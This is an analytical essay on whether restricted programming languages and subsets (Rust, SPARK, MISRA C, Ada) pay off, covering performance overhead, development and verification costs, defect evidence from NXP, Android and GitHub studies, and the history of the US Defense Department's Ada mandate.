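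| Program | Rust, AMD | Rust without checks, AMD | Rust, Intel | Rust without checks, Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection sort | 2.93 | 0.99 | 1.57 | 0.83 |
| Matrix multiplication, by index | 1.86 | 1.67 | 1.71 | 1.40 |
| Matrix multiplication, by iterator | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Binary search | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Quicksort | 1.02 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.99 |

Selection sort in Rust took almost three times as long as in C on the AMD machine, and removing the checks eliminated the whole difference. The extra comparisons caused only part of the slowdown. A redundant check also prevented the compiler from rewriting the inner loop to handle four elements per pass, as it normally would. Davis and colleagues then extended the compiler to make the check once, before the loop starts, and to use the original loop if the check fails. With that change, the sort ran as fast as in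 C and kept Rust's protection.

Removing the checks hardly sped up binary search, so it was slow for other reasons. For matrix multiplication, the programmer's style mattered most. The version that looks up each element by its index was much slower than C, but the version that uses an iterator, which goes through the elements in turn and so has no index to check, was about as fast as C. For 8 of the 12 programs, at least one Rust version came within 10% of C or beat it. This count uses the fastest Rust version of each program, so a team that translates its C line by line may well get slower code.

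Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha (2026) measured an even worse case in *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization*. Safety checks made a matrix multiplication in Julia, a language for scientific computing, 4.15 times slower. Checks for integer overflow slowed zstd, a compression library, by at most 6.9%. Their tool uses a logic solver to prove that some checks can never fail, and then deletes them. It made the Julia multiplication 3.78 times faster, recovering most of the lost speed. Some of today's overhead therefore comes from the limits of compilers and may shrink.

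Even a small slowdown can put off customers who care mainly about speed. The video decoder rav1d is a Rust version of dav1d, which is written in C. Aas (2025), in *$20,000 rav1d AV1 Decoder Performance Bounty*, reported that rav1d was about 5% slower than the original, enough to be a problem for potential adopters. Aas, who heads the project that commissioned rav1d, offered $20,000 for help closing the gap.

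Bounds checks explained little of the Rust decoder's slowdown. In *Optimizing rav1d, an AV1 Decoder in Rust*, Crane and Sen (2024) timed the decoder on a 1080p reference video, using eight threads of a desktop processor. The first version, which a tool had translated from C, was 3.8% slower than the C original, and still 3% slower without its bounds checks. Removing the checks from the finished version also helped only slightly. They also found that compiling the C decoder with a newer release of the same compiler made it about 3% slower. Potential adopters were therefore hesitating over a difference not much bigger than the effect of a compiler upgrade.

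### Slower writing and cheaper testing

Chapman notes in *Industrial Experience with SPARK* that programmers of real-time systems commonly compile Ada with its run-time checks switched off, to make programs smaller and faster. This is risky if a check would have failed. With SPARK, programmers can avoid the run-time cost of the checks safely, but they have to do the extra work of proving that no check can fail.

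Chapman's account of four projects calls for some caution because he worked for Praxis Critical Systems, which sold SPARK. Praxis built one of the four, the naval helicopter system SHOLIS, in 1996 and 1997 with about eight engineers who shared a single server. The program had about 14,000 statements, and the team proved roughly 9,000 small facts about it. Chapman reports that proof was significantly more cost-effective than testing at finding faults. The engineers had to be skilled, but no more than an employer would expect of anyone qualified for safety-critical work.

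Praxis also built the system that issues digital certificates for MULTOS smart cards. It wrote the core that enforces security, about 30% of the software, in SPARK and judged that coding everything in SPARK would be "simply impractical". The database connections, the links to Windows and the user interface were beyond the language's scope. The team had to decide early which parts to write in SPARK, but it had to follow the strict rules only where security depended on them.

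Lockheed wrote about 80% of the core software for the mission computer of its C-130J transport aircraft in SPARK. To certify the aircraft for civil use, the company had to carry out MC/DC testing, in which the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A decision with three conditions, such as `if (a && b && c)`, needs at least four tests. Engineers often run these tests on the real hardware, and a project may have only one or two sets of it. They may also have to repeat the tests after every correction.

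Lockheed reported saving 80% of its expected budget for MC/DC testing, while its programmers wrote code at close to the normal rate for Ada. In one example of where such savings can come from, engineers spent about 30 person-days on a test rig without finding an error in how data moved through a function. Locating and analysing the error with SPARK's checking tool took about one person-hour.

SPARK's share of the 80% saving is hard to determine. Chapman attributes some of the saving to Lockheed's mature processes, its formal requirements and its ability to generate tests from them. The saving is also relative to a forecast, which may have been too high. But the team achieved it with SPARK's basic flow analysis, before anyone had attempted a proof, so a firm that wants cheaper testing may not need proof, the most laborious part of the method.

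Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, a sales brochure, claims much larger gains. It says the C-130J project was four times as productive as comparable earlier programmes, and reports another fourfold gain on Lockheed's next aircraft, the C-27J. The brochure doesn't explain how productivity was measured, and the C-27J team reused some existing code, which would have raised its apparent output anyway. Vendors still supply a good deal of the evidence in this field. CIE's *New VDC Strategy Research Finds Memory-Safe Languages Cut Costs* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 500 embedded-software decision-makers, and the magazine filed it under "Advertorials".

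Zeigler (1995), in *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada*, also had a product to sell. He worked for Rational Software, which made tools for both languages but had a large business in Ada. Ada is stricter than C but not a subset of it, so his comparison bears on the cost of strictness in general, not on MISRA C or SPARK in particular. The study's great strength is its unusually good records. Verdix, which merged with another company in 1994 to form Rational, had spent eleven years developing a line of compilers and debuggers, partly in C and partly in Ada. Largely the same 62 people wrote both parts with the same tools, and the company had logged every change.

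The C code cost $10.52 a line and the Ada code $6.62. A line of one language may do more than a line of the other, so Zeigler also divided the costs by the number of features added. A feature cost $299 in C and $183 in Ada, a ratio of 1.63. On these figures, the stricter language made development cheaper. Zeigler thinks this is because Ada makes programmers spend more time describing their code, which lets tools and later readers find mistakes sooner and nearer to their source.

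However, the comparison was not an experiment. The team had written the oldest and largest parts of the product in C, which may have made them more expensive to extend. Ada's advantage in bug fixes per feature was smaller when Zeigler looked only at the most expensive components. He thought that design, testing and the skill of programmers and managers all mattered more than the choice of language.

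Checks added to make C safer also slow it down. The Verdix team added more assertions to its C code than to its Ada code, because Ada's compiler and run-time checks already caught many of the same mistakes. On most runs, the front end of Verdix's compiler, written in C, spent more than 10% of its time on these assertions. That is far more than the 0.30% overhead of Google's bounds checks, although the assertions tested for much more.

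*Detailed Comparisons of Ada and Other Third-Generation Programming Languages*, a National Academies assessment for the American military, accepts that Zeigler made a strong case for this one product but finds the wider evidence too weak to show that Ada is cheaper.

### The price of a full proof

A complete proof of correctness is the restriction that takes the most labour. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel in C with a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, estimates that design, documentation, coding and proof took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools. The group thinks it could repeat the work in fewer than 10. The kernel has roughly 8,700 lines, so the original team averaged about 350 lines per person per year.

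A 2016 blog post from the same team, microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, puts the total cost of seL4 at less than $400 a line, excluding one-off spending on tools and proof libraries. A paper from Trustworthy Systems puts the cost of verification alone at about $700 a line. The two figures probably differ because they count different things. The blog post also reports that seL4 cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof.

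A proof like this might seem cheap to a customer who already needs software certified to a high level of security. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification by conventional means, which gives less assurance than the proof. For most other software, a proof would be too expensive. At $400 a line, the roughly 200,000 lines of mission and backup software on the C-130J would cost $80 million, even if the cost per line did not rise with size. The group concluded that the approach "does not lend itself to casual software development".

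### Training, tools and old code

The restrictions seem to require only modest extra training, at least for capable people. Three quarters of the programmers Verdix hired had done substantial work in C, but fewer than a quarter had in Ada. They learned Ada on the job, mostly by copying the style of existing code. Zeigler found no sign that using Ada made them slower at first. But he measured progress in six-month steps, which would hide a difficult first few weeks, and most of the team had master's degrees. Lockheed, quoted in the Praxis Critical Systems brochure, said that typical developers needed no "inordinate amount" of extra training for SPARK.

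Tools have been a bigger obstacle for early adopters. Verdix sold Ada tools, yet it wrote its own products in C until 1986 because no good Ada compiler existed. On SHOLIS, rerunning some proofs after a change took days of computing. Chapman wrote a few years later that newer machines could repeat the project's entire proof overnight. Firms that wait can avoid much of this trouble.

Converting existing code is harder, and programmers tend to underestimate the work. The team on one of Chapman's four projects, a safety-critical control system, planned to write ordinary Ada and convert it to SPARK after testing. They designed the software in diagrams and used a tool to generate the code. This went quickly until they tried to convert the result. The generated code kept all its data at a single global level, whereas good practice in SPARK is to organise data in a hierarchy, and some of the code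 broke SPARK's rules. The team had to change it late in the project, progress slowed sharply, and the finished system did not meet its requirements. The lesson that customers should adopt SPARK early suits a seller of SPARK, but the account also reports a failure, which sellers rarely do.

The Rust video decoder is a more successful example. A tool had already translated the C code into Rust, but the result was full of unsafe operations. According to InfoQ (2024), three developers then needed more than 20 person-months to make it safe and fast, with more manual work than they had foreseen. They reduced the slowdown from 11% to 6%. More automated conversion can save labour but produce slower programs. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), the translated programs took between 1.16 and 2.62 times as long to run as the originals.

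Google, which has hundreds of millions of lines of C++, chose a restriction that can mostly be applied by recompiling existing code. Adopting it still took a long time. Engineers first ran the checks in tests, where they found and fixed hundreds of bugs, and then introduced the checks into production over several months. The protection is only partial, because C++ as a whole is still not memory-safe.

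### When the savings cover the cost

Restrictions usually make code more work to write and less work to check, so whether a firm gains depends on how it divides its budget between the two. Suppose a set of restrictions raises the cost of writing code by 20% and cuts the cost of verification (review, analysis and testing) by 30%. These percentages are invented, as are the budgets of the avionics and consumer firms in the table below. The middle row uses the shares Zeigler reported for Verdix, about 50% for new features and 35% for building and testing.

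| Budget | Writing | Verification | Added writing cost | Verification saving | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics firm | 25% | 50% | 5 points | 15 points | −10% |
| Verdix shares | 50% | 35% | 10 points | 10.5 points | −0.5% |
| Consumer software firm | 60% | 10% | 12 points | 3 points | +9% |

With these percentages, restrictions save money when a firm spends less than one and a half times as much on writing code as on verifying it. The avionics firm and the consumer firm can therefore reach opposite answers without either being mistaken, even if they use the same language, employ equally good programmers and agree about every effect of the restrictions.

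The avionics firm's 50% is a realistic share for verification. Croxford of Praxis and Sutton of Lockheed call that figure commonly quoted, in a paper that Praxis Critical Systems reprinted with its brochure. Lockheed could save most of its MC/DC budget only because certification required it to do MC/DC testing. A company that makes phone games does no such testing, so SPARK can't save it that money. The company can also release an update when players find a bug.

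One-off costs widen the difference. If each project costs $10 million, the avionics firm saves $1 million on each. It would recover $3 million in training and conversion costs after three projects, a plausible number for a company that builds on the same software for decades. The consumer firm loses $900,000 on every project, so it never recovers its one-off costs.

Real cost data fit this pattern only loosely. National Academies reprints figures that the consultant Donald Reifer collected from 190 projects. In airborne and space weapons, Ada cost $150 a line and C cost $175. In commercial products, Ada was more expensive, at $35 a line against $25. These figures match the calculation's prediction only if a line of Ada is treated as equal to a line of C. The same document gives averages of 71 lines of Ada and 128 of C for the same amount of function. On those averages, Ada would be cheaper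 in commercial products too, at about $2,500 per unit of function against $3,200 for C. Zeigler, however, found that Ada took slightly more lines per feature than C.

The calculation also leaves out everything that happens after release. Zeigler thought one could make a case for another three dollars of support, sales, marketing and administration for every dollar of development. If that were true of the consumer firm, restrictions that cut those other costs by 3% would offset the 9% rise in its development budget. The firm would save that much only if the restrictions prevented enough of the bugs that customers complain about, and if the firm, rather than its customers, was paying for those bugs.

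## Whether the restrictions reduce defects

Restrictions that make development more expensive can still pay for themselves if they prevent enough bugs. In an ideal test, many experienced teams would build the same product, half of them under the restrictions, and researchers would count the defects in each version. *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck et al., 2019) considers such experiments too costly to be practical. Researchers instead mostly study code that firms wrote for other reasons, and compare its defect density, the number of known defects per thousand or million lines. A program can have a low density of known defects because it has few defects or because nobody has looked hard for them.

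### Do MISRA violations point to faults?

Two studies at NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, tested MISRA C directly. Both used the 2004 edition and looked at products whose programmers had not followed any coding standard. That made it possible to compare violations with bug fixes, since a team that followed the rules would probably have removed the violations already. Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, began with a driver of about 91,000 lines for a small card that let phones receive television. Their method had three steps:

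1. They ran a checker on each version of the driver and recorded every line that broke a rule.
2. They used NXP's records, which linked each bug report to the lines that programmers changed to fix it.
3. They followed each violating line through the project's history. If a programmer changed or deleted the line while fixing a bug, the violation counted as a hit. Otherwise it counted as a false alarm.

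Some violations will coincide with faults by chance. Bug fixes touched 17% of all the lines in the driver's history, so someone who picked lines at random would be right 17% of the time. A rule helps programmers locate faults only if more than 17% of its violations fall on lines that bug fixes touched.

Programmers had broken 72 of the 141 rules at least once. Boogerd and Moonen report that nine of the 72 did significantly better than chance, while 29 had no hits. Even nine seems too high, because programmers had broken four of the nine only twice each, with one hit apiece, and two lines picked at random would include at least one hit 31% of the time.

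The second, larger study, *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2009), examined about 40 releases of a component for NXP's televisions, from June 2006 to April 2007. Around 30% of the component's lines broke at least one rule. Releases with more violations per line did not tend to have more faults per line, and the same was true of files within a release.

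The comparison across releases was just as discouraging for individual rules. Of the 88 rules that programmers had broken, 10 had a positive correlation with faults and 15 had a negative one, with more violations accompanying fewer faults. Boogerd and Moonen suggest that this could happen if a programmer fixes a bug and adds a comment explaining the fix in a style that MISRA forbids. Faults then go down as violations go up, although neither causes the other.

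Tracking individual lines gave better results, with ten rules consistently predicting faults better than chance. In the files under active development, between 10% and 40% of the violations of these rules were on lines that programmers later changed to fix a bug, compared with about 3% of violations in general. Three of the ten rules concern conversions between types of number, which can corrupt data. For example, a program that stores 300 in a one-byte variable is left with 44. An architect on the project already suspected that such conversions had caused some known faults, and the team was working to correct them.

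By contrast, one rule accounted for 83% of violations. It was almost certainly the ban on comments that begin with `//`, which has by far the most entries in the study's data. The compiler discards comments, so breaking this rule is very unlikely to make a television fail.

A firm can't simply copy the ten good rules, because the good rules differed between the two projects. Boogerd and Moonen count only one rule that did well in both, although the revised version of their pilot study shows two. If the list changes this much between two television products from the same company, it will probably change more between a television and a braking system. Boogerd and Moonen recommend that a long-running project start with a small set of rules and add those that predict defects well in its own code.

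Many bugs arise because a programmer forgot to check something. Fixing them only adds new lines, so the method has no old line to match with a violation, which makes the rules look worse than they are. On the other hand, a match shows only that a violation and a fault shared a line, not that one caused the other.

A more serious limitation is that both teams wrote their code without MISRA. The studies therefore show how well violations locate faults in such code, but not whether programmers who follow the rules from the start make fewer mistakes. Counting faults also doesn't measure the rules' other benefits. In the television component, programmers broke the bans on recursion and dynamic memory allocation 118 times in all, and none of those violations located a fault. But the main benefit of those bans is that they make it possible to calculate how much memory a program will use.

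### How compliance can add faults

Les Hatton, a British software researcher, had already argued that MISRA C contained too many rules with no demonstrated connection to failure. *Language subsetting in an industrial context* (Hatton, 2005) sorts rules by the evidence behind them. Some are purely matters of taste, such as requiring every local variable name to begin with `L_`. Hatton put the ban on `goto` among the rules that could plausibly prevent failures but have no measurements to support them. He wanted a subset with only rules that measurement had tied to actual failures, such as the rule against reading a variable before it has a value.

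Useless rules can do harm as well as waste time, because every change to a program might introduce a new fault. Suppose a checker finds f real faults and g harmless violations in every thousand lines, and the team has to correct them all. If each correction has a probability p of introducing a new fault, the number of faults afterwards is

p × (f + g).

Compliance makes a program worse if correcting the violations introduces more faults than the program had to begin with. Hatton estimated that typical commercial C has about 8 faults per thousand lines. He ran both editions of MISRA C on seven commercial packages, about 135,000 lines in all, and calculated that the 2004 edition produced at least 35 harmless violations for each real fault, down from about 50 in the 1998 edition. He took the probability that a correction introduces a new fault to be 0.15, from a 1984 study by Edward Adams of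 IBM. With these numbers, a team that corrected all 288 violations in a thousand lines would remove the 8 original faults and introduce about 43 new ones.

That result is probably far too pessimistic. Adams measured the risk of repairing real defects, which is much harder than adding a pair of braces. With 35 harmless violations for each real fault, correcting them all adds more faults than it removes only if more than one correction in 36, or 2.8%, introduces a new fault. The rate for trivial corrections could well be lower. The argument also applies only to old code, because a programmer who follows the rules when writing new code has no violations to correct.

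For old code, though, the warning is sound, and MISRA itself now gives a similar one. Boogerd and Moonen thought full compliance might have made the driver in their pilot study less reliable. For 61 of the 72 rules, fewer than 15% of violations were hits, so at Adams's rate, correcting violations of those rules would have added more faults than it removed.

Hatton concluded that both editions were "far too noisy to be of any real use" unless teams chose carefully which rules to follow. MISRA has revised the rulebook several times since, so his figures don't describe the current edition. At least one of his complaints has held up. He named the rule that each function should have a single exit as one of the noisiest in the 2004 edition, and the NXP television component had 591 violations of it with no hits. MISRA dropped the rule from the default set in 2025.

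### Memory-safety bugs in Android

Microsoft had spent years giving its C and C++ programmers tools and guidance, but its *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) says these were "demonstrably not preventing" memory-safety vulnerabilities. Google's Android team had the same problem and began writing new parts of the operating system in Rust.

Google has found far fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line in Rust than in C and C++. Vander Stoep reported in November 2025 that Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. Vander Stoep describes this as a more than thousandfold reduction, though the ratio of the two figures is about 5,000.

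The single vulnerability was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would also have stopped attackers from exploiting it, because the allocator places guard pages around certain blocks of memory, and a program that writes into a guard page crashes.

Luck alone can't explain a gap this large, even though the estimate depends on one vulnerability. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. At the upper end, 5.6 vulnerabilities in 5 million lines would be 1.1 per million, still about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

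The age of the code is a bigger concern. People have been searching Android's C and C++ for vulnerabilities for many years, whereas the team wrote most of its Rust from 2023 onwards. The Rust code must still contain some undiscovered vulnerabilities, but there would have to be 500 of them to reduce the difference to a factor of ten.

The two bodies of code may also serve different purposes. Google's engineers chose which components to write in Rust and may have left some of the most error-prone work in C++. The best comparison would be between new Rust and new C++ written for similar purposes, but Vander Stoep doesn't break down the figure of 1,000 by age or type of component, so nobody outside Google can make it. I would not rely on the exact ratio, but I doubt that differences of this kind could account for most of it.

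About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as prone to vulnerabilities as ordinary C and C++, they should have produced about 200. Vander Stoep suggests they produced fewer because most of Rust's checks still apply inside an unsafe block, programmers keep the blocks small enough to reason about, and reviewers give them extra attention.

Other evidence comes from engineers who review old bugs and judge which ones a different language would have prevented. *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security* cites such a review of Firefox's page-styling component. The engineers judged that writing it in Rust from the start would have prevented 51 of its security bugs, or 73.9%. This method has the advantage of keeping the component the same, but it depends on the engineers' judgment and leaves out any new bugs that a Rust version might have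 had.

Public vulnerability databases are a poor way to compare the languages, because people apply different standards to each. without.boats' *What constitutes a vulnerability?* says that reports about Rust libraries typically describe a function that a programmer *could* use to cause a memory error without writing unsafe code. By that standard, C's `memcpy` would be a permanent vulnerability, since anyone can overflow a buffer with it, but in C people normally blame the program that misuses the function. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) also warns against comparing raw counts for this reason. The difference in standards makes Rust look worse than it is, so it can't explain Android's results.

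Vander Stoep also reports that Google's team rolled back, or undid, medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as comparable changes in C++. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Teams roll back changes for many reasons besides memory errors, so if Rust caused the lower rollback rate, it prevents a good deal of other breakage too.

The comparison is fairly careful. It covers only Google's own Android developers, many of whom work in both languages, and it matches changes by size. But two changes of the same size aren't always equally risky. A hundred new lines in an old C++ component may disrupt dozens of components that depend on it, while a hundred lines in a new Rust component may affect almost nothing else. Developers also have some choice over what they work on, and those who are keen on Rust may be more careful than average.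 Google has also invested heavily in Rust and would like the investment to look wise. The rollback figures are encouraging, but factors like these could account for a fourfold difference much more easily than a thousandfold one.

### Bugs that Rust's checks miss

People can now use AI to search for the hidden bugs, and they have found some in code that other Rust programs depend on. In November 2026, Microsoft's FORGE Lab announced several memory-safety bugs in Rust's standard library. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) explains that some of them let a program written entirely in safe Rust trigger undefined behaviour, which the language is supposed to prevent.

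Bae traces the bugs to the library's unsafe blocks, whose authors trusted something they should not have:

- **Code that might panic.** Suppose a function moves some items out of a list, runs code supplied by its caller, and then updates the list. If the caller's code panics halfway through, the list may still include items that it no longer owns, and the program could release their memory twice.
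- **Code that might be wrong.** A function might ask an object supplied by its caller how many items it holds, and reserve memory for that number. If the answer is too low, an unsafe block that believes it could write past the end.
- **The underlying system.** An unsafe block might assume that the operating system always behaves as expected.

The compiler can also have bugs. In one of several tests described in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), the company asked its model Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe, and Claude produced counterexamples instead. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude found several dozen, including a five-line program that reads memory after releasing it. The program takes a reference to an item in an array but, while still working out which item, destroys the part of the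 array that holds it. The compiler had missed this conflict since April 2019, and the bug was still open on 3 December 2026, along with about 178 similar issues.

These findings disprove any claim that safe Rust is perfectly safe, but they do little to change the comparison with C. Anthropic describes its discoveries as bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the usual sense, since a programmer would have to write rather odd code to trigger them. Researchers had also found such bugs in Rust before. Georgia Tech reports that Rudra, a tool Bae helped build, scanned 43,000 Rust packages and found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs, or about one for every 160 packages. Two of them were in the standard library. When maintainers fix a bug in the standard library or the compiler, every program that uses it can benefit, whereas each C program has its own overflows to fix.

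Rust also does not prevent many other security bugs. Openwall (2026) published an AI-assisted audit of Rust packages with 63 confirmed findings, each with a working demonstration. Many were not memory errors. Some were panics, which an attacker may be able to use to shut down a service. Two of the bugs were in the Chromium browser project's Rust code for processing images. Google had moved some of Chromium's image handling to Rust because images from the web may be malicious.

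### Bugs across languages on GitHub

The Android figures come from one company and mainly concern one kind of bug. In 2014 Baishakhi Ray and colleagues tried to measure bugs of every kind in 729 popular projects, written in 17 languages, from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They examined about 1.5 million commits, or recorded changes, and counted a commit as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "error" or "fix". They then used a statistical model to estimate how the number of bug fixes varied with the language, allowing for each project's age, size, number of developers and number of commits.

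Eleven of the 17 languages had significantly more or fewer bug fixes than average, but the differences were small. Where an average project would have 4 bug fixes, the later version of the model predicted about 4.8 for a similar project in C++ and 3.1 for one in Haskell, a much stricter language. Many readers still took the study as proof that stricter languages lead to better software.

Berger and colleagues obtained the data and found serious problems. Some of the supposed TypeScript code dated from 2003, years before the language existed. These files were actually translated text, which uses the same `.ts` ending. The search for "fix" had picked up a commit about "infix operators". Ten professional developers helped check a sample of 400 commits by hand and judged that 36% of the supposed bug fixes were not bug fixes.

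The original analysis had also tested many languages at once without correcting for chance findings. With 16 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup>, or 56%. After Berger and colleagues corrected what they could, only four of the eleven associations remained. C++ had more bug fixes than average, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer. Those three have little in common; Haskell, for example, checks types before a program runs, while Clojure and Ruby don't. Even for C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, the predicted numbers of bugs overlapped so much that the difference would be hard to notice in practice.

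Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that the reanalysis largely confirmed their results and that its correction for chance findings was too severe. They pointed out that they had always called the effects small and had warned that the cause might be the kind of person who prefers a strict language. Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019), in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, answered that a milder correction changed the result for only one language. They also doubted that data scraped from GitHub could settle the question.

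I think Berger and colleagues make the stronger case about the data, since Ray and colleagues never showed that the remaining errors were harmless. But the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because both accept that any effect is small and that there may be none. The study also has little direct bearing on restricted subsets, since Rust was not among the 17 languages and the data didn't show which C projects, if any, followed MISRA's rules.

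### Which restrictions have good evidence

Memory errors are a small share of all bugs but a large share of dangerous ones, which explains how Android could see a thousandfold improvement while the GitHub data showed almost no difference. In the data that Ray and colleagues collected, memory errors made up only about 5% of bug fixes. A language that prevented all of them would reduce the total by about 5%, which no one could detect reliably in data where a third of the labels are wrong. The true share may be even smaller, because Berger and colleagues found fewer than half as many memory bugs when they tried to reconstruct the categories. Yet memory errors are usually estimated to cause about 70% of security vulnerabilities in software written in C and C++. Vander Stoep reports that in 2025 they fell below 20% of all vulnerabilities in Android for the first time.

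The best-supported claim is that writing new code in a memory-safe language prevents nearly all memory-safety vulnerabilities. The evidence that it also reduces other defects is weaker and comes mainly from Google's rollback figures. A company therefore has a strong reason to adopt Rust if it worries about attackers, but much less reason if it mostly worries about miscalculated invoices.

The evidence supports only a few of MISRA C's rules, and those on numeric conversion are among the more promising. The evidence also gives firms good reason not to rewrite working code just to comply. Whether following MISRA C from the start reduces faults is still unknown, because neither Hatton nor Boogerd and Moonen compared teams that did so with teams that didn't.

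None of these studies tested SPARK or the Power of Ten. The case for them depends less on defect counts, because engineers can derive much of what they guarantee from the program itself. For example, an engineer can calculate the most stack space a program can use without data from other projects. Defect counts would still help show how often programs run out of stack space, and so how useful that guarantee is.

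## Mandates, certification and liability

A developer has little financial reason to accept a stricter language when most of the harm from bugs falls on customers, passengers or taxpayers. Outsiders have tried to create such a reason. The US Defense Department ordered its suppliers to use Ada. Safety standards tie the approval of aircraft, cars and industrial equipment to language restrictions. Courts and, more recently, legislators have made developers liable for the damage bugs cause.

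### The Ada mandate

By one widely cited estimate, the Defense Department ran software in at least 450 languages and dialects in the 1970s. Often only the original developer could maintain a system, which made maintenance expensive. The department commissioned a single language, Ada, to replace the others. Many programmers had to accept a stricter language than they would have chosen, as they would with a compulsory subset.

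The US Department of Defense required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983 and extended the rule to most of its other software in 1987. *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada*, a 1989 report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the department had not kept complete records of which projects used Ada and had not shown that the language helped control costs.

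Congress made the rule law anyway, in a single section of the *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 1991* (1990), Public Law 101-511. From June 1991, the department had to have all its software written in Ada "where cost effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991) explains that congressional committees thought too many systems still used other languages and that this was delaying the savings they expected.

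To use a language other than Ada, a project needed a waiver from a very senior official. It had to choose the language from an approved list and show that it would cost less over the software's life. GAO found that some armed services required a waiver for any non-Ada code, while others required one only when such code exceeded a certain share of the total. In an April 1991 memo, which Kee circulated to Ada users, the Air Force treated cases where Ada was not cost-effective as rare exceptions.

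Few projects asked for a waiver from the Defense Department's Ada mandate. *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council review that the department requested, reports that the services had granted only 31 waivers since 1992 and had approved most requests. Yet in 1994 only 33% of the department's mission-critical code in conventional high-level languages was in Ada. Another 22% was in C, which had never been on the approved list. Some of the non-Ada code was older than the mandate or exempt from it, but 31 waivers could not have covered the rest, which means that many projects had ignored the rule.

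Managers feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, so some used C without permission and others used Ada where it made no economic sense. The offices that granted waivers lacked the expertise to judge all the requests that full compliance would have produced, and they could keep up only because so many projects bypassed them.

### Bad policy or no enforcement?

If the mandate failed on its merits, tools were a large part of the reason. Ada became available in 1980, but compilers good enough for production took several more years, and the first ones were large, slow, unreliable and expensive. New processors usually got a C compiler first and often got an Ada compiler last. Makers of databases and other commercial products supplied C interfaces, but the Ada versions could arrive months or years later and cost more.

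Programmers also had career reasons to prefer other languages to Ada. The National Research Council committee found more than 1,000 mentions of languages and tools in job advertisements in two newspapers. Fewer than 3% were of Ada, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23%. Defence budgets were shrinking, and an engineer who expected to look for civilian work had good reason to prefer C++.

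The committee thought the mandate had often done harm in payroll, logistics and other areas with strong commercial products. Some teams rejected useful tools for building screens and menus just because the tools did not generate Ada. The Aerospace Industries Association wanted the mandate to end, even though its members said that Ada had reduced their error rates.

The opposing view is that the department never really tried the policy. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reported that neither Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge, nor any other Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver. The law also set no penalties. Hagerty (1992), in *ADA AND THE MANDATE*, a post to an online discussion group, recounts a conversation with a congressional aide who said he had drafted the law. The aide agreed that commands might be evading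 it. Any that did had no reason to document the evasion, but the aide said Congress could not add penalties without documented cases of widespread evasion.

Even senior officers could ignore the rule. Robert Dewar, whose company sold Ada compilers, wrote that a project director had asked him for a tool to translate Ada into C++. The director's team wanted to stay with Ada, but the general in charge insisted on C++. Dewar told this story in a discussion started by Harbaugh (1997), *(unverified) Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)*.

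Each explanation fits a different kind of software. For weapons and other combat systems, the military could buy few commercial products, and Ada's record was fairly good. The National Research Council reports that at a NASA laboratory that wrote flight-dynamics software, Ada programs had less than half the defect rate of Fortran programs between 1988 and 1994. Better enforcement would probably have helped with combat systems. For payroll, it would mostly have forced more offices to commission custom Ada programs when they could have bought something cheaper. A narrower rule would have been easier to defend, and officials might then have been more willing to enforce it.

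The evidence for using Ada in weapons also has weaknesses. The committee called the available data insufficient on their own and relied partly on expert judgment. Two of its members came from companies that sold Ada products.

The mandate changed how some suppliers worked. By the mid-1990s the department had about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapons and command systems, and contractors who knew the language. It also used far fewer languages than before, though the National Research Council could not say how much of that decline came from policy and how much from the market. Hardly anyone outside defence and a few similar fields adopted Ada. By one estimate, fewer than 5% of American professional programmers used it.

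### How the mandate ended

The National Research Council committee advised the department to keep the Ada requirement for "warfighting" software and drop it elsewhere. Even in combat systems, the rule would apply only to subsystems that were critical or longer than 10,000 lines, and up to 5% of a subsystem's code could be in other languages. A review of each project's whole software plan, with outside experts taking part, would replace the separate waiver. The committee did not expect the commercial market to sustain Ada, so it also wanted the department to either spend about $15 million a year on Ada tools and training or drop the requirement entirely.

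Some in industry wanted to leave the choice to developers. The committee objected that the department bought its systems one at a time and focused mainly on the initial price. A bidder could offer a cheap, fragile system, and the department's staff often knew too little about software to reject it.

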